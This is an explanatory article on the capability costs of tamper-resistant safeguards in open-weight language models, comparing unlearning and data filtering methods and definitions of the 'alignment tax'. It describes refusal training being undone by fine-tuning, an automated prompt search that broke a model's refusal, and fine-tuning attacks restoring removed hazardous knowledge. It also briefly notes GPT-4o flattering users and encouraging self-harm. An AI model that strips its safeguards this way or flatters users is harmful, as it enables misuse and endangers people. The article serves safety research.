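# Narrow and general capability costs of removal-resistant AI safeguards

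## What removal-resistant safeguards are and what they remove

A removal-resistant safeguard is a protection that a developer builds into an AI model to persist even when someone with a full copy of the model tries to train it away. Researchers more often call these safeguards "tamper-resistant". They matter mainly for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and above all for models that developers publish for download. Much of the work concerns biology, because developers have begun to warn that their models could help someone make a biological weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects several of these warnings. In one, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or produce such weapons.

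### Open weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a program structure and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits open weights with letting outside researchers study a near-frontier model directly and spreading control over the technology to more people. But a developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its usual means of preventing harm.

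A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious use, check who its customers are, and withdraw the model if problems emerge. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. But it cannot recall downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues say is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Nor can it enforce filters that sit outside the model, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer decides whether to run the filters too.

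That leaves safeguards the developer can build into the weights themselves, but users can change the weights too. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text. Fine-tuning has many ordinary uses (organisations routinely fine-tune models on their internal documents) and is one of the main reasons people want open weights. It also makes the most common safeguard very weak.

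### Why refusals are shallow

That safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines requests of that kind. This takes a short round of training, but another short round can undo it. The *Deep Ignorance* blog post from EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper of the same name, adds that users can undo it by accident while fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose.

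A model acquires most of its core knowledge during pretraining, according to the evidence that Casper and colleagues review. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). Refusal training comes later, uses far less data, and mostly shapes how the model responds. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" and rarely alters the capabilities underneath. If a refusal is such a wrapper, a model that declines to discuss a dangerous virus still retains nearly everything it learned about that virus, in the sense of facts that its weights allow it to reproduce.

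In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked Yi-34B, an open-weight chat model, a question about engineering influenza, and it refused to answer. An automated search for prompts that defeat refusals got it to start answering within 50 steps. The researchers then ran the same search on a copy of the model from which they had tried to remove the hazardous knowledge, and that copy was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. They tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, so the test illustrates the difference between refusing to answer and lacking the knowledge, but doesn't measure it.

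### From refusal to ignorance

If a model still has dangerous knowledge after being trained to refuse, the obvious remedy is to remove that knowledge. EleutherAI gives the example that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is of little use to a bomber, even if it never refuses a request. Developers have two main ways to produce a model without dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is further training that tries to remove or suppress knowledge a finished model already has, and pretraining data filtering leaves text on the dangerous subject out of the data before training begins.

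Neither makes a safeguard permanent. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removal onerous. Some methods that nominally remove knowledge are not removal-resistant. Li and colleagues found that their unlearning method did not stop a model from relearning cybersecurity through fine-tuning, and they recommended it for models that stay on a company's servers. A developer who used such a method on an open-weight model would give up the capability for little lasting protection.

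O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the approach works for precise scientific facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents, and fails for propensities such as toxic language, which need no special knowledge. Their hypothesis fits the mixed results of the filtering experiments they compare, and it helps explain why researchers working on removal-resistant safeguards study virology much more often than toxic language.

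Some capability loss is therefore the purpose of the design. Li and colleagues write that unlearning "inherently reduces model capabilities", and they worry that it may harm defenders as much as attackers. For a model on a company's servers, they propose giving ordinary users the unlearned version and approved virologists or security professionals the original. This doesn't work with open weights, because anyone can download the original once it is published, and if the developer publishes only the restricted version, virologists are restricted too. At least with data filtering, the restricted model lacks stored knowledge but can still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about a hazardous paper when the prompt included its abstract.

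### Three kinds of loss

Suppose a developer publishes a model that is ignorant of dual-use virology, that is, of knowledge about viruses that serves both medicine and weapons-making.

The intended loss is the drop in performance in the hazardous domain, the field whose knowledge the safeguard targets. This model can no longer explain how laboratories reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence, or what published experiments found when researchers made a pathogen more transmissible. The developer sees these failures as evidence that the safeguard works, though a vaccine researcher with an honest use for the answers may see them differently.

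Spillover loss is an unintended drop in capability in an adjacent domain, meaning benign knowledge close to the hazardous domain. College biology is the closest example. Questions about how a virus enters a cell and copies itself, or how the immune system recognises an infected cell, are at risk because they share vocabulary and much of their content with dual-use virology. A question about photosynthesis is much safer, although it belongs to the same course. Spillover occurs because no method separates hazardous from benign knowledge exactly. A filter that relies on words such as "pathogen" will discard some weapons-related papers and some nursing textbooks, because the word appears in both. Unlearning uses a forget set, the data the model should become bad at, and a retain set, the data it should stay good at. It has a similar weakness, and Li and colleagues warn that a badly specified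 target deletes either too little or too much.

General loss is an unwanted drop across capabilities unrelated to the hazardous domain, such as solving equations, summarising leases or writing computer programs. The virology model should do all of these as well as before. Narrow loss means intended and spillover loss together, without any general loss. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) makes similar distinctions. It scores models separately on forget, retain and general questions, and sorts unlearning methods into classes ranging from "no-op" to "globally destructive".

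### How researchers measure the losses

The intended loss is hard to measure directly, because a public exam on how to make weapons would itself help people who want to make them. Li and colleagues therefore created a proxy test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its published version contains 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

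The design divides knowledge into three colours. Green is general biology that every pupil learns, red is hazardous knowledge such as instructions for producing smallpox, and yellow is the expert material in between. WMDP's questions are all yellow and cover precursors, neighbours or components of the red material, in the hope that a model without the yellow knowledge will also lack the red. For instance, research on making known pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to developing new viruses, so a model without knowledge of the first should also lack much of the second.

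Experts flagged sensitive questions, and the team removed them to keep the public set harmless. The 122 biology questions removed this way served as a private check. Two models scored about as well on them as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for knowledge of the more dangerous facts. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

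The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has about 1,200 questions on six topics:

- dual-use virology
- bioweapons and bioterrorism, largely the history of past programmes and attacks
- reverse genetics and easy editing, which includes methods for reconstructing viruses
- enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent
- viral vector research, on modified viruses that carry genes into cells
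- expanding access, on how pathogens could become easier to obtain

The yellow zone contains much legitimate science, including work on viral vectors, which Li and colleagues acknowledge gene therapies depend on. They included the topic because they judged that wide public access to the information would bring little benefit and might do harm. One sample question is about which vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist might well want to know.

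Researchers most often measure general ability with MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each subject. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing examination. Random guessing yields 25 percent. Untrained people recruited online scored 34.5 percent, and the researchers estimated that experts, each in their own field, would score about 90 percent. Researchers still use MMLU alongside WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, measures forgetting with WMDP and general utility with MMLU.

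Four of MMLU's 57 subjects overlap with biology, so the average score mixes general loss with some narrow loss. O'Brien and colleagues therefore measure unrelated knowledge with the other 53 subjects, and benign knowledge near the hazardous domain with high-school and college biology.

Li and colleagues applied an early version of their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, targeting biosecurity and cybersecurity together. Their reported scores illustrate the virology example.

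| Test | What it bears on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | intended loss | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| MMLU virology | intended or spillover loss | 52.4% | 22.9% |
| MMLU college biology | spillover loss | 65.3% | 64.6% |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | mostly general loss | 58.5% | 57.0% |

The model's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell most of the way to chance, while its accuracy on college biology barely changed. The drop in virology is harder to classify. Li and colleagues regard virology as an introductory subject and conclude that their method removed too much, which makes the drop a spillover loss. O'Brien and colleagues leave virology out of their benign set because it overlaps so heavily with WMDP-Bio, which puts the drop closer to an intended loss. Whether the loss counts as spillover or intended depends on a judgement about which virology is safe to teach, which no benchmark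 can settle.

The table also shows that an average can easily hide a narrow loss. If every subject counts equally, a drop of almost 30 points in virology lowers the MMLU average by about half a point. Even the college-biology score may be too broad to reveal such losses. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found that unlearning in biology reduced performance by roughly 3 percent on school and college biology and by 51 percent on benign questions closely related to the target.

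### The two questions

An alignment tax is anything developers spend or lose by making a model aligned or safe, compared with a version without the measure. A loss of general capability clearly counts. Whether the narrow loss counts is debatable, because the developer intended part of it. The answer affects how large a tax these safeguards seem to impose compared with the alternatives.

A safeguard's success also depends on whether developers and users accept the lost capability. Developers are affected when they publish a model that does worse than a rival's in part of biology, and users are affected when they need that part. Users of open-weight models can download a different model or try to train the missing knowledge back in. If they do either, a safeguard that barely lowers a model's MMLU score could still fail.

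## Whether a loss confined to a hazardous domain is an alignment tax

Researchers have used the term "alignment tax" for delays, extra spending and lost capability. A safeguard that removes only dual-use virology capability could impose a small tax in one of these senses and a large one in another, so whether the loss counts as an alignment tax depends partly on which sense people mean.

### From lost time to lost capability

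The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about development time. In February 2017 the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay titled *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, which the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists as further reading. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.) The Alignment Forum's *Aligning adds time* presents the claim for readers to vote on. The claim is that a careful project to build an aligned AI would take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a reckless project to build an unaligned one with the same ideas and similar computing resources.

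According to Wiktionary, the term *alignment tax* first appeared in an August 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. The tax is the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In a summary below *AI Alignment Landscape*, Christiano's post about the talk, a reader points out that his main slide applies the tax to alignment and not to competence.

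Under a strict reading of Christiano's definition, a loss confined to a hazardous domain would not be an alignment tax, however large it was. He defines an aligned system as one that tries to do what the person in charge of it wants, and a model that helps a terrorist reconstruct a virus is doing what the terrorist wants. Removing the model's knowledge of virology makes it safer, but doesn't make it try any harder to do what that person wants.

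Few people now use the term so strictly. The entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, treats "alignment tax" and "safety tax" as synonyms and includes extra developer time and computing as well as lower performance. It describes two extremes, one with no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, and one with a maximum tax, where aligning the system destroys all its performance. Christiano thought developers could be persuaded to accept a tax between these extremes, or research could reduce it.

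Some authors still use "alignment tax" mainly to mean slower development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to build AGI, uses the term for the computing and time that safety work takes from development. Under that definition, the tax includes the work of removing virology from a model but not the resulting loss of virology knowledge.

### Leike's performance tax

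Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides alignment taxes into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Development taxes are the effort and money that alignment takes. His rough guess was that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Time-to-deployment taxes are the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI later cut it to about three for a "pretty good" model.

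Removing virology from a model incurs some development tax and some time-to-deployment tax, because people have to decide what to remove and then test the result. But the dispute about narrow losses is over the performance tax, which Leike defines one capability at a time. If the unaligned model has performance Z on capability X, and the more aligned model has a lower performance Z' on X, there is a performance tax on X.

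Leike's definition doesn't require X to be harmless or useful to many people, and it doesn't average over subjects. By that definition, Li and colleagues' unlearning method imposed a tax of about 36 points on hazardous biology and less than one point on college biology.

Leike cares about such taxes because they discourage developers from using alignment techniques. Suppose several companies have equally capable pretrained models, and one aligns its model more thoroughly but loses performance on X. Customers who care about X then have a reason to switch to a competitor's model that is less aligned but better at X. The more aligned model loses market share, and other companies learn to avoid the technique. Leike thought even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch easily. He added that a tax discourages adoption even without competition, because customers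 value a weaker model less.

Leike's example is DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety measures that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways. Still, the example resembles a narrow loss. He called the restrictions a performance tax because the model did worse on some uses than it could have, and he didn't ask whether it did worse on average.

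The market argument is probably stronger for open-weight models, since a user who is unhappy with one can download another. It also has an awkward consequence, because some customers who care about dual-use virology want to misuse it, and Leike's definition counts their loss like anyone else's. However, all his examples of a tax from safety restrictions involve legitimate uses. Leike leaves open whether to count a loss that the developer wanted, and there are three plausible answers.

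### "The loss is the product"

One answer is that the intended loss is not a tax, because it is what the safeguard was meant to achieve. If a developer sets out to make a model ignorant of how to enhance a pathogen, that ignorance is a success and should not be reported as a drawback.

This answer follows from an argument that Stephen Casper, who later co-led the *Deep Ignorance* project, made in his 2023 post *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*. Casper argued that language models should know only what they need to know, because harmful capabilities survive safety training. He treats unwanted capabilities as liabilities, so removing one is a gain. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 paper on standards of evidence, gives a related reason. It holds that alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, whereas mainstream AI research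 has to show what a system can do. By that standard, a researcher hopes for a score near chance on hazardous questions.

Another argument for leaving the intended loss out is practical. A measure that includes it favors less effective safeguards, so it is of no use to someone choosing between them. Suppose two unlearning methods start from a model with 65 percent accuracy on the hazardous questions. One lowers it to 29 percent and the other only to 55 percent, and neither affects anything else. If the drop counts as a tax, the effective method has a tax of 36 points, while the one that barely works has a tax of 10. A method that did nothing would have a tax of zero and rank best.

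*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a way to avoid this problem. It defines the capability cost of alignment as the capability lost when a model reaches a stated safety target, which lets developers compare methods at the same level of safety. If the target is near-chance accuracy on hazardous questions, every method that reaches it has roughly the same intended loss, so the comparison depends on their other losses. This helps a developer choose between two safeguards that both remove the knowledge, but not decide whether to remove it at all, because only one of those options has the intended loss.

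The virology example exposes a weakness in the argument that such a loss is not a tax. A developer wants to remove the red knowledge in Li and colleagues' scheme, but the safeguard works by removing the yellow knowledge around it. If losing the red knowledge is the intended result, losing the yellow is part of the capability cost of achieving it. The vaccine researcher who wants to know how laboratories reconstruct a virus is asking about reverse genetics, which is yellow. To say that she has lost nothing of value, one would have to show that no model needs to know such things. Casper's principle that models should know what they need to doesn't show this, because a model that a vaccine laboratory uses may well need reverse genetics.

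### Legitimate users lose something

On the opposite view, a loss is an alignment tax whenever it affects someone with an honest use for the capability, whatever the developer intended. Similarly, a tobacco tax is still a tax on smokers even though governments impose it partly to reduce smoking.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) in effect argue that a loss confined to a hazardous domain is an alignment tax, though they describe it as harm to beneficial uses. They argue that unlearning dual-use knowledge, in fields such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety, "could strongly affect beneficial uses". Their example is detailed information about software vulnerabilities, which security professionals need but attackers could misuse. Whether such knowledge is hazardous depends on the context in which someone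 uses it, but unlearning removes it from every context.

Barez and colleagues add that removing hazardous knowledge could make the model itself less safe. A model that no longer understands a kind of vulnerability may fail to recognise and avoid it in new situations. Similarly, a model without the relevant virology knowledge might help to plan a risky experiment because it doesn't know what makes the experiment risky. This is speculative, but if it happens, the removal could weaken other safeguards that depend on the model understanding what is dangerous.

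A developer that keeps its weights private can reduce this tax. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use papers for trusted users only. With open weights, anyone who has the papers can connect them to the model, including the people the safeguard is supposed to stop.

Under this answer, if a vaccine researcher and a terrorist ask the virology model the same question, the researcher's loss is a tax and the terrorist's isn't, although the model's accuracy has fallen by the same amount for both. This seems the most sensible way to describe what happens to the researcher, but it makes the tax hard to measure. A benchmark measures the drop in accuracy, but not how many people need the answers for honest work or how much they need them.

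### Counting only the side effects

Many researchers avoid the question by measuring only capability loss outside the target domain. This approach counts spillover loss and general loss as taxes, but not intended loss.

Published definitions are often narrower still. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as a model's general score before safety training minus its score afterwards, where the general score is an average over six datasets. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as a sacrifice of general performance, such as in problem solving, code completion and understanding conversations. Under definitions like these, a loss counts as a tax only to the extent that the general tests cover it. Spillover loss in virology could easily go uncounted, along with the intended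 loss.

The definition can also shape the training. Sun and colleagues use a small sample of general tasks, such as reasoning and coding, to work out which changes to the model would make it worse at them, then remove those changes from each step of safety training. The method improved the balance between safety and general scores on the two models they report, but it protects only abilities that resemble the sample. If benign virology is in neither the sample nor the tests, the method does not protect it and the results would not show its loss.

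Barez and colleagues use a broader standard they call locality, under which unlearning should leave the model's benign capacities unaffected. College biology is benign, so this standard covers spillover loss as well as general loss.

Counting only side effects as the tax gives developers something to improve, because a better filter or a more exact unlearning method can reduce spillover, whereas any method that works must produce the intended loss. But someone has to decide where the target domain ends. Li and colleagues count MMLU's virology questions as benign and O'Brien and colleagues do not, so the same model with the same scores has a virology tax of almost 30 points by the first judgement and none by the second.

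A developer can also lower its reported tax without changing the model by widening its definition of the target. For example, if it finds heavy spillover into benign virology, it can say that all virology was part of the target. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that precise boundaries matter in real deployments and that drawing them usually leaves grey areas. They did not try to draw such boundaries and used the existing hazardous-knowledge benchmark as their target.

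### What "no degradation to unrelated capabilities" covers

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining data produced "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". Similar statements are common in work on targeted safeguards, and a reader could easily take them to mean that the safeguard causes no loss of capability at all.

For someone who doesn't count intended loss as a tax and isn't worried about spillover, that is what the statement means. For someone who also counts side effects, the statement covers general loss but leaves open whether the loss spills over into benign virology, which is related to hazardous virology. The other biology scores in the same study only partly fill this gap, because the measures of unrelated knowledge and benign biology both omit virology and medical genetics, the two MMLU subjects where spillover is most likely.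 For someone who counts every loss to legitimate users, the statement is compatible with a large tax on anyone who works in virology.

O'Brien and colleagues caution that their filters removed a lot of training data, which may affect the model in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect.

### Weighting the loss by user

If a tax falls on legitimate work, its size depends on who is working. The following formula makes this explicit. It is this reference's own and comes from no published source:

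T(u) = Σ s(u, d) × [Z(d) − Z'(d)]

T(u) is the tax on user u. For each domain d, s(u, d) is the share of the user's legitimate work in that domain, and Z(d) and Z'(d) are the model's scores there without and with the safeguard. The sum runs over all domains, and each user's shares add up to 1. Malicious work isn't counted, so a terrorist's loss of help with it adds nothing to the tax.

Suppose a safeguard leaves general capability scores unchanged but lowers scores by 50 points in the adjacent domain of benign virology and by 40 points in the hazardous domain. These numbers and the two users in the table are invented.

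| Domain | Loss in points | Ordinary user: share of work | Ordinary user: tax | Virology laboratory: share of work | Virology laboratory: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0 | 95% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Adjacent | 50 | 4% | 2.0 | 60% | 30 |
| Hazardous | 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 20% | 8 |
| Total | | 100% | 2.4 | 100% | 38 |

The ordinary user loses 2.4 points and might not notice, but the laboratory loses 38 and would probably look for another model. By Leike's market argument, the developer could therefore keep nearly all its users while losing nearly all its virologists. Averaging over users would hide this just as averaging over subjects does. With one such laboratory among a thousand users, the mean tax is still only about 2.4 points.

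The example also suggests that whether intended loss counts as a tax may matter less than it seems. Counting only side effects lowers the laboratory's tax from 38 points to 30, which is still large, while counting only general loss lowers it to zero. Most of the laboratory's loss is in the adjacent domain, so a developer who wants to know whether virologists will accept the model should first find out how much benign virology capability it has lost. A perfectly precise safeguard would eliminate the adjacent loss and leave a tax of 8 points, all of it intended.

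The formula oversimplifies how people use models. It counts a 40-point loss as twice as bad as a 20-point loss, but a model that answers 30 percent of four-option questions correctly is close to useless, and a laboratory might stop using it for virology well before its accuracy fell that low. The formula also assumes that each piece of work belongs to one domain. Writing a program to analyse viral gene sequences requires both coding and virology, and a model that lacks the virology may fail at the whole task. Finally, the shares of work don't measure how much each answer matters. A nurse may ask about an unusual infection once a year and badly need the answer.

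### Extra computing cannot replace missing knowledge

Leike preferred to express a performance tax as extra computing, because its cost in money is easy to work out. If the more aligned model needs T percent more computing when it answers questions to get from Z' back to Z, the tax is T percent. The extra computing can go to best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and a person or program picks the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 uses twice the computing, so its tax is 100 percent.

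In his next example, Leike mistakenly calculated that a model which needs best-of-4 on 10 percent of tasks has a tax of 4 × 10 percent, or 40 percent. As a reader pointed out, the model would have had to answer those tasks once anyway. Answering 90 percent of the tasks once and 10 percent four times takes 130 percent of the normal compute, so the tax is 30 percent.

The measure works when the model has a fair chance of being right on each try. If that chance is p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that is right half the time reaches 75 percent with two tries. If p is one in a thousand, reaching 50 percent takes 693 tries, a tax of about 69,000 percent. If p is zero, no number of tries is enough, so the tax has no finite value.

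Counting a question as solved when any of several samples is correct overstates how useful the model is, because someone still has to recognise the correct answer. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random will pick the right letter at least once in ten tries about 94 percent of the time, which doesn't help a user who doesn't know which letter is right. O'Brien and colleagues also tested their filtered models on each answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options. Accuracy was about chance, so more samples from such a model would mostly be more guesses.

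*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for engineers, makes a roughly similar distinction. If careful prompting or a few examples bring a capability back, the guide calls the loss an alignment tax, because the knowledge is suppressed and not erased. If the original model succeeds at a task and the fine-tuned one fails completely, it calls the loss catastrophic forgetting. This distinction helps engineers choose a repair, but it would count refusals as a tax and exclude removal-resistant losses precisely because they are harder to undo. The guide also gives a drop of 2 to 5 percent on MMLU as a typical limit for an acceptable tax. Li and colleagues' unlearned model lost only 1.5 points on the full benchmark, so it could pass this check despite its loss in virology.

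One could keep Leike's idea and count other ways of getting back to Z, such as putting the right papers in the prompt or training the model on the missing subject. For open-weight models, the effort needed to restore the knowledge is then both a tax on a vaccine laboratory and protection against an attacker. If both need the same effort, a safeguard that is twice as hard to remove imposes twice the tax on the laboratory. In practice, the effort may differ somewhat, since O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good training data is the main obstacle for an attacker, and a virology laboratory may already have papers and data that an attacker would need to collect.

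### A geometric account

None of these definitions predicts which capabilities a safeguard will damage. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a mathematical theory that would. A language model's internal state, as it processes text, is a long list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. One direction makes the state safer, and each capability has a direction that improves performance fastest. Alignment moves the state by a limited distance B.

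The tax rate for a single capability is the square of the cosine of the angle between its direction and the safety direction. At 90 degrees the rate is 0, and a developer can make the model safer without touching the capability. If the two directions lie on the same line, the rate is 1. For one capability, the largest safety gain ΔS that a developer can get with a capability change ΔC is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

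where α is the angle. Suppose benign virology lies at 120 degrees to the safety direction, which gives a tax rate of 0.25. A developer who accepts no loss in benign virology (ΔC = 0) can still get about 87 percent of the maximum safety gain. To get all of it, the developer has to accept a capability loss of half of B.

At α = 0 the equation gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, although Young describes this case as an unavoidable trade-off between them. A one-for-one loss requires opposite directions, at α = 180°. The tax rate is 1 in both cases because the cosine is squared. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and a capability are tied together, while the sign of the cosine shows whether the capability suffers. Dual-use virology clearly does, since the safeguard is meant to reduce it.

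Measuring a rate for each capability could, in theory, separate narrow from general loss. The rate would probably be near 1 for dual-use virology, intermediate for benign virology and nearly 0 for summarising leases. Young suggests that developers could measure the directions before any safety training, and so know in advance what they will damage.

The overall tax rate cannot separate a loss confined to a hazardous domain from a general one. It measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space spanned by all the listed capabilities. If dual-use virology is on the list and points directly against safety, the overall rate is 1, even if every other capability is unaffected. Removing it from the list may lower the rate almost to 0. Whoever draws up the list therefore has to decide whether hazardous knowledge is a capability worth counting, which is the original dispute.

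The theory is more useful for identifying which losses better engineering could avoid. Young splits the tax into a part that shrinks as models get larger and an irreducible part. The shrinking part exists because a model with limited room has to store unrelated things in overlapping ways. The irreducible part comes from the subject matter. In Young's example, advanced chemistry may overlap with reasoning about the synthesis of dangerous compounds "because the relevant knowledge is the same knowledge". If that is right, some spillover from virology safeguards should fade in larger models and some should remain. Researchers could tell the two apart by measuring the same capabilities across models of different sizes. In Christiano's terms, developers can reduce the first part but can only decide whether to pay the second.

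So far this is a prediction. Young shows that the theory fits several earlier findings but doesn't count them as evidence, since other theories would fit them too. The theory also describes small changes to an existing model, averaged over many inputs. Making a model ignorant of a whole field may be too large a change for the theory to cover, and data filtering doesn't start from an existing model. Young also notes that distinguishing a chemistry homework question from one about synthesis may take more than one safety direction.

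## Experiments on safeguards added after training

Most attempts to build removal-resistant safeguards start from a trained model, because modifying one takes far less compute than training a new one. The best-known methods are RMU, circuit breaking and TAR. RMU mostly reduces capability in and around the hazardous domain, but fine-tuning can restore most of what it removes. TAR resists fine-tuning for longer, but it also makes the model worse at subjects unrelated to the hazard.

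### RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues published representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) with the WMDP benchmark. The method works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy on two kinds of text. On text from the forget set, training pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a fixed random direction, so that later layers receive something close to noise. On text from the retain set, training keeps the activations close to those of the frozen copy. Averaged over many texts, training minimises

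L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h gives the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the frozen copy, x_f is forget text and x_r is retain text. The random direction is u, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets how much the retain text counts.

The second term protects only text that the model processes in much the same way as the retain set. A passage on how the immune system recognises an infected cell may resemble the forget text more closely, in which case RMU disrupts the model's processing of it too. That would explain why Zephyr-7B's performance fell so much more in virology than in college biology. The formula also has no term for later training, so it controls how the model handles hazardous text at release but not how quickly a user could reverse the change.

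### Circuit breaking

Andy Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, in 2024 to interrupt a model that has begun to produce a harmful answer. The developer leaves the original weights unchanged and adds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The adapters are trained until the model's activations on harmful text point at right angles to the original ones, while those on ordinary text stay the same. Circuit breaking accepts any direction unrelated to the original, whereas RMU pushes the activations on all hazardous text towards one random direction.

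Circuit breaking barely lowered general capability in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The model's score on MT-Bench, where another language model grades conversations out of 10, fell from 8.1 to 8.0. But once the model was fine-tuned, circuit breaking made it no harder to misuse than ordinary refusal training did, and possibly easier. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 84.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

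### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues ran that comparison to test their own method, tampering attack resistance (TAR). TAR adapts meta-learning, which is normally used to find weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly, to find weights from which a model learns one subject badly.

The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard. For biology, this resembled RMU and mapped the activations for each token of hazardous text to a random vector. Then come 750 rounds of training, each with the same steps:

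1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how confidently the fine-tuned copy predicts further text from the hazardous domain.
3. Change the model itself so that the same attack would leave the copy less confident.
4. In the same update, penalise changes to the model's predictions and activations on retain text.

The rounds add up to 48,000 simulated attack steps, so applying the method to large models takes a lot of computing. Step 3 uses a shortcut, because calculating exactly how each weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computing. The program calculates which way the attacked weights should move, then applies that movement to the weights from before the attack.

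The choice of target in step 2 matters a great deal. An earlier method tried to maximise the attacker's prediction errors. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the errors rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but they quickly fell again. TAR instead maximises entropy, spreading the model's predictions as evenly as possible over all next tokens. With that target, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

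The final, conference version of the paper (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025) compares TAR with RMU on Llama-3-8B in three hazardous domains. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly. The last column shows the average across 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Hazardous domain | Safeguard | General score | Hazardous score | Hazardous score after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
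| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

RMU and TAR both reduced the capabilities they targeted. In biology, though, the attacks restored about 86 percent of what RMU had removed, but only about 17 percent of what TAR had removed.

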